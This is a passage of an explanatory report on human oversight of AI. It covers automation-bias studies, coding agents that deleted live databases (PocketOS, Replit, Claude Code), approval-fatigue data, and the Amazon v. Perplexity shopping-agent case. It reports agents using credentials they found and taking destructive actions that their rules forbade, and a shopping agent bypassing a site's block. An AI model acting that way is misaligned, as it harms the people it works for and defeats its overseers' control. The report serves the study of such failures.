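If the system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer wrongly overrules 3% of its correct answers, the reviewer must catch more than 57% of the errors to improve accuracy. If the system is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy even if they catch every error. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are. A hospital might accept many needless second looks to prevent one fatal dose.

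The formula also shows why the override rate is a poor target. According to Green, official guidance on the GDPR warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. A bank could satisfy that guidance by having clerks reject some scores for no good reason. Green would rather improve or abandon a system so unreliable that people must keep correcting it.

Green's other objection is political. A promise of human oversight makes a faulty system easier to approve, then shifts the blame to the person at the end of the process. Elish calls that person's position a moral crumple zone, and a legal duty of oversight requires someone to fill it. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.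 The detective may well have been careless, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system.

This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to many of the 41 policies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the Act's oversight duty adds to requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and record keeping, and is aimed particularly at the risks those requirements leave. The Act also bans some uses. But for the uses it permits, it does not require evidence that people decide better with the system than without it. Green considers such evidence essential.

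### Hiring and lending with a biased assistant

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a small loan that tripled in value, and chose how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted which applicants would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, while a "fair" model did not. In both hiring and lending, the generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

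The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The screen showed how the model graded each characteristic, and the researchers warned the people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These overseers had much of what Article 14 calls for, including an explanation of the output, a warning about the system's limits and complete freedom to override it.

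Human oversight did not prevent discrimination. Professionals favoured women when working alone, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory generic model as the fair one.

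Yet they followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following the model every time. They ignored a lot of useful advice and still took on some of the model's bias. This can happen even when the model influences each choice only slightly, because people still feel that the choice is their own.

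The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of human oversight. Choosing someone to add up numbers is very different from hiring a colleague, and the professionals saw only the information the model had and never learned how their choices turned out. In interviews, participants said their value lay in judging an applicant's particular circumstances, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, similarly argues from a study of lending that human judgement is essential in ambiguous cases.

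When their own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, interview participants put the company first. Only 13 people took part, but this finding is more worrying for Article 26 because the people who oversee an AI system will usually be employees of its deployer. The European Commission (2025), which had proposed the AI Act's oversight rule, concluded in its summary of the study that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

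### When reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Doctors have deferred to AI much more in some experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures show that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but they do not predict error rates in practice, because the AI was simulated and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong on 30% of cases.

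Research on newer systems has found similar results. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI.

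Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker when experts did work from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a language model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of its fabrications, and the two together made fewer errors overall.

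Ease of checking may explain part of the difference between the cardiologists and the radiologists. If a model invents a finding, a cardiologist can look for it in the scan report. When the cardiologists questioned the model about a fabrication, it also corrected the error. A radiologist who doubts a mammogram rating has to redo the whole task by reading the image again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. People corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. For the refund desk, this suggests that putting the order and the returns terms beside each draft could help more than another reminder to be careful.

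By contrast, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, finds mixed results in earlier research on time pressure and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

Most of these experiments test whether people follow bad advice. People also overlook problems that a system failed to flag, and a button for rejecting the system's output doesn't help in those cases. For example, if a hiring tool never shows the recruiter a good applicant, the recruiter has no recommendation about that applicant to override.

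### Which remedies have evidence

Warnings about automation bias seem to do little, but skill in the underlying job helps more. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system, and the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not prevent discrimination. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found an odds ratio of 0.09 for level of training. At that ratio, if a less trained resident had a 50% chance of showing automation bias, a more trained one would have a chance of about 8%. The sample is too small to trust the exact figure, but the radiologists in Dratsch's study showed the same pattern. A deployer would probably gain more from assigning experienced staff than from sending novices on a course about AI.

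Explanations are the most popular change to the interface, but their record is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which they increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has better support and reduces over-reliance, but they have to do the whole task each time. A refund clerk, for example, would have to work out every answer and would need the model only for the wording.

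Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer also makes automation bias measurable. If the software records the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer and the reviewer's final answer, a deployer can count the cases in which a correct first answer became a wrong final one. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this as more precise than counting all errors, because it excludes mistakes the reviewer would have made anyway. A deployer could use the method on a random 5% of cases and still keep most of the time the AI saves.

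None of the experiments described here tested a second human reviewer, so the two-person rule for biometric matches rests mainly on common sense. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 16%. But if 30% of all errors are invisible to anyone looking at the same screen, and the reviewers' other misses are independent, two reviewers who each miss 40% overall will both miss about 31%, so the second reviewer helps much less. Two officers comparing the same blurred photograph with the same suggested face are probably closer to this case. A second reviewer helps more if they have different information and don't know the first reviewer's answer.

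Institutional checks do not depend on any one person spotting the error. Before a public agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that officials decide better with it than without it, and then obtain public approval. No experiment described here tests the approval stage, which could be slow or become a formality. There is better evidence for comparing decisions with and without the system, because the Joint Research Centre found its effect that way. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend monitoring outcomes and reviewing overrides.

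Checking many decisions together is nearly essential for detecting discrimination. Suppose a recruiter choosing between one man and one woman has no real preference, but a tool makes them choose the man 55% of the time. Over 12 such choices, chance alone can move the result by about 28 percentage points either way, so neither the recruiter nor a supervisor could detect the bias. Reducing that margin to five points takes roughly 400 choices. The Digital Omnibus makes some of this analysis easier by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but it does not require them to check for it.

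The logs that Article 26 requires could supply part of the data, but a small employer might make only 100 such choices in six months, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. To detect a five-point tilt, the developer or a regulator would have to combine records from several employers that use the same tool.

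## Coding agents with access to live systems: the PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments, along with the backups stored with it. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and the agent's written instructions prohibited such actions, but it had found a credential that made the deletion possible. The deletion took about nine seconds, and a "stop" button, which the AI Act will require for high-risk systems, helps only if somebody has time to press it.

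### From a test system to the live data

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Some reports name the wrong companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied only the model. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but the key was for Railway.

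*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a version of the system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage on Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion request, and the volume turned out to hold the live data.

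PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

At least one copy of the data survived, contrary to the popular story that the agent destroyed them all. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it within an hour, which must mean an hour from when he stepped in. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database.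 Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer asks for them. The deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen, and Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

Railway changed the most after the deletion. It now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion request sent by a program or deleting the backups. It also promised to make clearer how much access each token gives. Crane showed his new setup to an interviewer for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, but the article doesn't describe it. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

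### What the instructions forbade and the token allowed

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which newspapers called a confession. One rule was never to guess, and another barred "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the second rule didn't literally cover deleting a storage volume, though it was plainly meant to prevent that kind of action. ServiceNow's interviewer, who saw the project's rules on Crane's screen, says they directly prohibited destructive commands the user hadn't requested.

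The reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked for an explanation will generate a plausible one, and as the interviewer points out, that text may have no causal connection to what happened. The session log is much better evidence because it records the commands in order. The reply does suggest that the rules were available to the model, so the problem probably wasn't a failure to supply them.

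A written instruction is part of a model's input, and it makes some outputs less likely without ruling any out. As Crane puts it, "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Railway's servers checked only the token. They had no access to Crane's rules and no information about the task, and the request looked the same as one from an ordinary deployment script. In practice, the agent had the permissions of every credential it could find on the machine.

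Each step also looked ordinary by itself, because developers' tools open files, use tokens and send requests to cloud providers all day. This is one reason for proposals to apply rules to several steps together.

### Five places where the deletion could have stopped

*Least privilege* is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. The PocketOS token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway's customers cannot restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that they can restrict one to a single project, or to one environment within it, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments and largely right about operations. Of the kinds of access Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside apps, which ask the user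 for particular permissions, is described as finer than that. If the domains belonged to live services, a token for managing them had to reach the live environment, where it could presumably have deleted the volume as well. Railway's customers wanted something narrower too, as they wrote in a forum thread by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

An expiry date would have helped even with a token this broad. If the token had expired after an hour, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. Short-lived tokens are less convenient for scheduled scripts, which need another credential to renew their access, and somebody has to protect that credential too.

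PocketOS only partly separated testing from live operation. It had a staging environment, but a token on the same machine gave access to both staging and the live system. In its reply to Crane, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. With separate accounts, a wrong guess would have produced an error message. Separation can also fail in ways that are hard to see. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds after a user told it to change only a test copy. A Windows directory junction, a folder that links to another folder, led from the copy to the original.

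Confirmation is the protection people usually think of first. Many websites ask users to type the name of whatever they are about to delete, but an agent can do this too. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person's phone. The message would also have to make clear what would be deleted. The request to Railway identified the volume only by a code, so someone who saw just the request might have approved it, believing it concerned a test system. Asking every time would be a nuisance for companies whose scripts legitimately delete temporary storage, so a provider might require confirmation only for volumes in live use.

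Railway already had the fourth protection, delayed deletion, but only for deletions made through its website. A customer who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it, while a program's request to delete the same volume took effect immediately. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a delay of even an hour would have been enough. An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state before serious harm results. Whether an action is reversible depends on the system that carries out the command as much as on the command itself. A delay doesn't help if nobody notices the mistake, and delaying the deletion of a volume doesn't protect individual database records that an agent overwrites. A delay also can't undo the leak of a confidential file once someone outside has read it.

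When everything else fails, separate backups limit the loss to whatever changed since the newest copy. With a copy from the previous night, PocketOS would have had to reconstruct a day of bookings instead of three months. But the backups have to be out of reach of the credential that can delete the original data. A second volume in the same Railway account would have been just as exposed, since the token covered the whole account.

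Of the five, delayed deletion seems to give the most protection for the effort. One change by the provider protects every customer, and nobody has to predict how an agent will go wrong. PocketOS's service would still have been down until someone undid the deletion, but that is a much smaller problem than a Saturday without bookings.

### Why approval prompts wear out

An *approval prompt* stops an agent before an action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command. The PocketOS deletion went through without an approval prompt. Mondaq suggests that whoever set up Cursor may have relied on it too much, since they didn't configure it to require manual approval for irreversible commands.

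An approval prompt might not have saved the database. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Reading each prompt for 20 seconds would take over half an hour a day, and a dangerous command would appear only about once every ten working days. Most people will start to approve commands without reading them, a habit known as *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. According to Resilient Cyber, the company reported earlier in 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. A rate that high could mean that nearly all the commands were fine, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, which shows that they are willing to refuse when they have something to judge. The two rates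 aren't strictly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

Many people also switch the permission prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

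Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how many dangerous commands get through, which approval rates alone can't show. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the low initial rate is more troubling because it suggests that showing fewer prompts would not alone make people careful.

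The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and the experiments on medical and other reviewers found less automation bias among experts doing their own work, so an engineer reviewing a command that affects her own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most prompts with automatic approval. Under that system, a separate automated check allows actions it rates as safe and blocks those it rates as risky.

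In the experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the software's. Adding human approval after the automated check would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The software made automatic approval the better choice here, but about a tenth of the commands got past both the software and the testers. Since August 2026, automatic approval has been Claude Code's default on most individual and team plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This leaves the hardest cases to human reviewers, who did worst in the company's own test.

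Experienced users rely less on approval prompts even when the default doesn't change. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving to supervising, which is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. This kind of supervision keeps a project on course, but it would not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds.

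### Replit and the later deletions

Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes to the live system. Like Crane's rules, the freeze was an instruction, and it evidently didn't remove the agent's ability to make changes. As in the PocketOS case, the agent produced a fluent apology afterwards.

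Newer models have made similar mistakes. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and wiped it. Backups saved only part of the data. On 4 November, while handling a request to renumber pages, Claude deleted the autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Cross reports that Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

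Published cases don't show how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits from a large number, but the bigger problem is that nobody knows how much agent use produced those cases. A company that loses data privately has good reasons to keep quiet, while Crane's post drew 4.5 million views in 48 hours, according to ServiceNow. If reported deletions doubled in a year when agent use tripled, the rate would fall by a third, though the headlines would suggest it had risen.

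The records behind such counts are often rough. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April, while *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated 27 April. Anyone who merged the two lists by date would count the event twice. The OECD entry's AI-generated summary also describes significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data.

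Developers' usage records are a better source, but so far they cover narrower questions. In Claude Code sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Because all these sessions had been flagged, the percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. They may also differ because people who choose different settings give their agents different work.

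### The model or the access

Most commentators blame the people and companies that gave the agent its access. ServiceNow writes that the model "didn't fail" and that everything around it did. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) similarly argues that in PocketOS and three other incidents, the agent did what it was built to do. That claim goes too far, because nobody built Cursor to search for a token meant for another job and delete a company's storage with it. ServiceNow also has a commercial interest in its diagnosis, since it sells software for controlling agents.

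There is good evidence that the model was partly at fault, much of it from its developer, Anthropic. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a test report published with the model in February 2026, two months before the deletion, describes several incidents from Anthropic's internal use. An employee had asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the model was not logged in. It searched for a token, found one, and used it without asking, though it had information showing that the token belonged to another user. In another case it used a Slack token it had found on the computer to post a message from an employee's account. It also shut down all of a user's processes when only one seemed to be broken. In the PocketOS deletion, the model likewise used a credential it happened to find and applied a drastic fix to a small problem.

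Yet the same system card reports that Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor across more than 100 coding scenarios, which included wiping data volumes. Crane had paid for the best model available, and it was probably safer in this respect than the one it replaced. Developers can reduce the problem much further. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of a later Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25% of the time on a test of destructive actions in live systems, compared with 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

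So large a drop shows that this behaviour depends on how a developer trains a model, and customers can reasonably demand improvement. It doesn't make a powerful token safe to leave lying about. If a model failed in 0.8% of tempting situations, and the situations were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 of them would be

$$1-(1-0.008)^{100}\approx 55\%.$$

Real situations are probably less tempting than test cases, but a busy company's agents may meet far more than 100.

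The deletion required both a broad token and a bad guess by the model. Narrowing the token is the more useful fix, because the same guess would then have led only to a refused request. A better model would have avoided this deletion but left the broad token in its file, where a thief, a faulty script or another agent could still use it. This is a strong reason to concentrate on access, even for someone who thinks the model behaved badly.

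Several parties share the blame for the access. PocketOS stored the token in an ordinary file and had no recent backup elsewhere, although Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway made the broadest token the easiest to create and let programs skip the delay that protected people using its website. Cursor, according to Crane, advertised guardrails against destroying live systems, but they didn't work. Railway could have prevented the loss most easily, while Crane's customers had no control over any of it. Whether a company can excuse itself by calling its agent "rogue" is a question for liability law, and the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has given his view on it.

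Restricting an agent's access works less well when its job requires dangerous powers. Suppose PocketOS had asked the agent to delete unused volumes. The agent would have needed a token that could delete volumes, and even a token limited to that operation could have deleted the live database. Railway could have refused to delete any volume in active use, and a delay would have left time to undo a mistake. Beyond those safeguards, PocketOS would have depended on the model to pick the right volume or on a person to check the list before the agent began.

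## Shopping agents: Amazon against Perplexity, and signed permission to pay

A shopping agent has to be able to spend its user's money, which is a dangerous power. It also does most of its work on other companies' websites, whereas the PocketOS agent was working in its own company's account. A user may be happy to let the agent log in and buy for her when the shop would rather keep it out. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over this conflict. In August 2026 the case produced the first federal appeals ruling on whether such an agent breaks American hacking law.

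### What Comet does in a customer's account

The agent is part of Comet, Perplexity's web browser. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, divides Comet into three parts. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches pages as any browser does. An optional Assistant, also on the user's computer, reads the displayed page and can click on it. The AI models run on Perplexity's servers, which receive screenshots from the Assistant and send back instructions on where to go next.

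Once the user has logged in to Amazon, her browser holds a cookie, a string of characters that Amazon issues to recognise her on later pages. The browser sends the same cookie as a credential whether she or the Assistant clicks, so the Assistant can fill a basket and check out as her. According to EFF, her password stays on her own device.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Customers could have trouble returning items because the accounts weren't theirs. Perplexity agreed to stop. According to Amazon, Comet appeared in customers' own accounts in August 2025, identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and when Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24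 hours, Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025, four days after Kaba's letter. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

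### Whether Perplexity or the user entered the store

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the federal claim requires that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was allowed, and obtained information by doing so. Amazon must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

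Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a site can withdraw a company's access even when users have willingly given that company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this rule to AI agents. Judge Maxine Chesney did so on 9 March 2026, when she ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The order never took effect because Chesney suspended it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

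At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung raised the possibility that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. The court's opinion of 4 August, written by Judge Milan Smith, instead treats the user as the one who enters. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court found that only the user's browser communicates directly with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never do. It then considered whether Perplexity gets in by using the Assistant as its tool, and held that sending instructions to the Assistant doesn't amount to entering Amazon's servers. The Assistant can't be the intruder either, because the statute applies to persons and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

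The court thought *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter, because the judges in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it had permission. The court was also wary of Amazon's reading of the CFAA because the CFAA is a criminal statute, and under that reading an ordinary shopper might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity get in. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

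That caution about criminal liability is the best part of the ruling. The court's treatment of the Assistant is less convincing, since Perplexity's servers choose its clicks and the customer may not be watching. The result also depends heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own computers, they would contact Amazon directly and this defence would probably fail, even though the customer would have given the same instruction and made the same purchase. For this reason, WSGR Data Advisor advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections to other firms' systems.

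Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (quoted in MLex, 2026), but the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling rested on a finding that those servers do not contact Amazon's, so Amazon could bring back the hacking claims if it proved that they do.

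Amazon now relies more on contract law, which the Ninth Circuit expressly left available. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites an encouraging precedent for site owners. The data company hiQ won an appeals ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon's position is a little harder if only its customers accepted its terms for the accounts in question. It might then have to argue that Perplexity wrongly induced them to break those terms.

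### The customer's permission and the shop's

Perplexity argues that a customer who may search Amazon, compare prices and click "buy" should be able to ask someone else to do it for her. According to Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity says Amazon is denying customers the right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". Perplexity also says Amazon objects because an agent ignores adverts and sponsored results. EFF adds that a veto over the tools people use to visit websites would undermine competition. Besides Comet, those tools include screen readers, which read pages and help blind customers press buttons.

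The problem with the delegation argument is that a customer can pass on only the permission she has, and Amazon gave her an account on conditions. A shop can turn away a personal shopper even if the client is free to come in herself. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It applied the same principle in September 2026, when it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon told Muse users that they had agreed to terms forbidding the agent.

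Some of Amazon's complaints concern harm to the customer. Kaba writes that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and doesn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery. A customer who knows this can reasonably decide to use Comet anyway to save time. Security is a better reason to refuse an agent, because a hijacked account harms Amazon as well as the customer. Kaba cites reports that attackers could take over Comet's Assistant with one click on a malicious link, or get it to ask users for their bank details.

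These arguments make a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for letting a shop ban them all. A shop that can recognise an agent can watch for fraud and investigate mistakes. But it can also block the agent, which Ropes & Gray notes Perplexity prevented by refusing to label its own. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the reasons for which a large shop may refuse them. The CFAA does neither, and a court deciding whether somebody broke into a computer is poorly suited to devising such a compromise.

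The ruling also puts customers at more risk. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue users, since the court held that they are the ones accessing its site. Amazon has little to gain from suing its customers, but it could presumably close their accounts.

### When an agent's purchase binds its user

American law generally treats an order placed by an agent as the user's own. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Under the act, two such agents can form a contract even if nobody on either side knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable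 to the person being bound.

UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and make the person who uses it generally responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit also called Comet's Assistant a tool, which protected Perplexity. In a dispute over a purchase, the same idea makes the user responsible for paying.

Under UETA, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can escape the consequences if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She has to notify the other party promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. A shop can't remove this right in its terms. The rule would help someone who typed 11 instead of 1 on a website that took the order without a confirmation page.

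The rule fits a shopping agent badly because it covers mistakes "made by the individual", and here her software made the mistake. She could answer that the software is her tool, so its mistakes are legally hers. Even if a court agreed, most online shops show a page where buyers can correct an order, and her agent would have clicked past it. She would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is more likely to release a buyer if the seller knew or had reason to know about the error. A shop that saw only a logged-in customer ordering size 7 shoes had no reason to suspect a mistake.

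### Whether the bank has to refund it

If the money came from a bank account, the user might ask her bank to reverse the payment. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, limit customers' losses from unauthorised transfers, in some cases to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card quickly. A transfer is "unauthorized" if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

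How this applies to an agent's mistake is unsettled. If the agent is only the customer's tool, she started the transfer herself and it was not unauthorised. If the company running the agent counts as the person who started it, she still faces an obstacle, because the definition excludes transfers by someone to whom she gave the card, code or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official interpretation applies this exclusion even when the person goes beyond what the customer allowed, as when a relative borrows a debit card to buy milk and buys a television.

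The customer's best reply is that she gave the agent a payment credential for one purpose and up to one amount, not general access to her account. Anything beyond those limits was therefore outside the access she gave. This argument is stronger if she can prove the limits, but with an agent such as Comet, the evidence might be a chat history held by the company she is blaming.

### Signing a purchase with Google's protocol

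Google published the *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2) in September 2025, with more than 60 partners including Mastercard and PayPal. It replaces the chat history with *mandates*, digitally signed records of what the user asked for and what the merchant offered. The user's device signs a record with a secret key, and others can then check that this key signed exactly this text. Changing even one digit of the price would make the check fail.

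In the 2025 version, a purchase with the user present goes as follows:

1. The user asks for shoes, and the agent writes down the request as an *Intent Mandate*.
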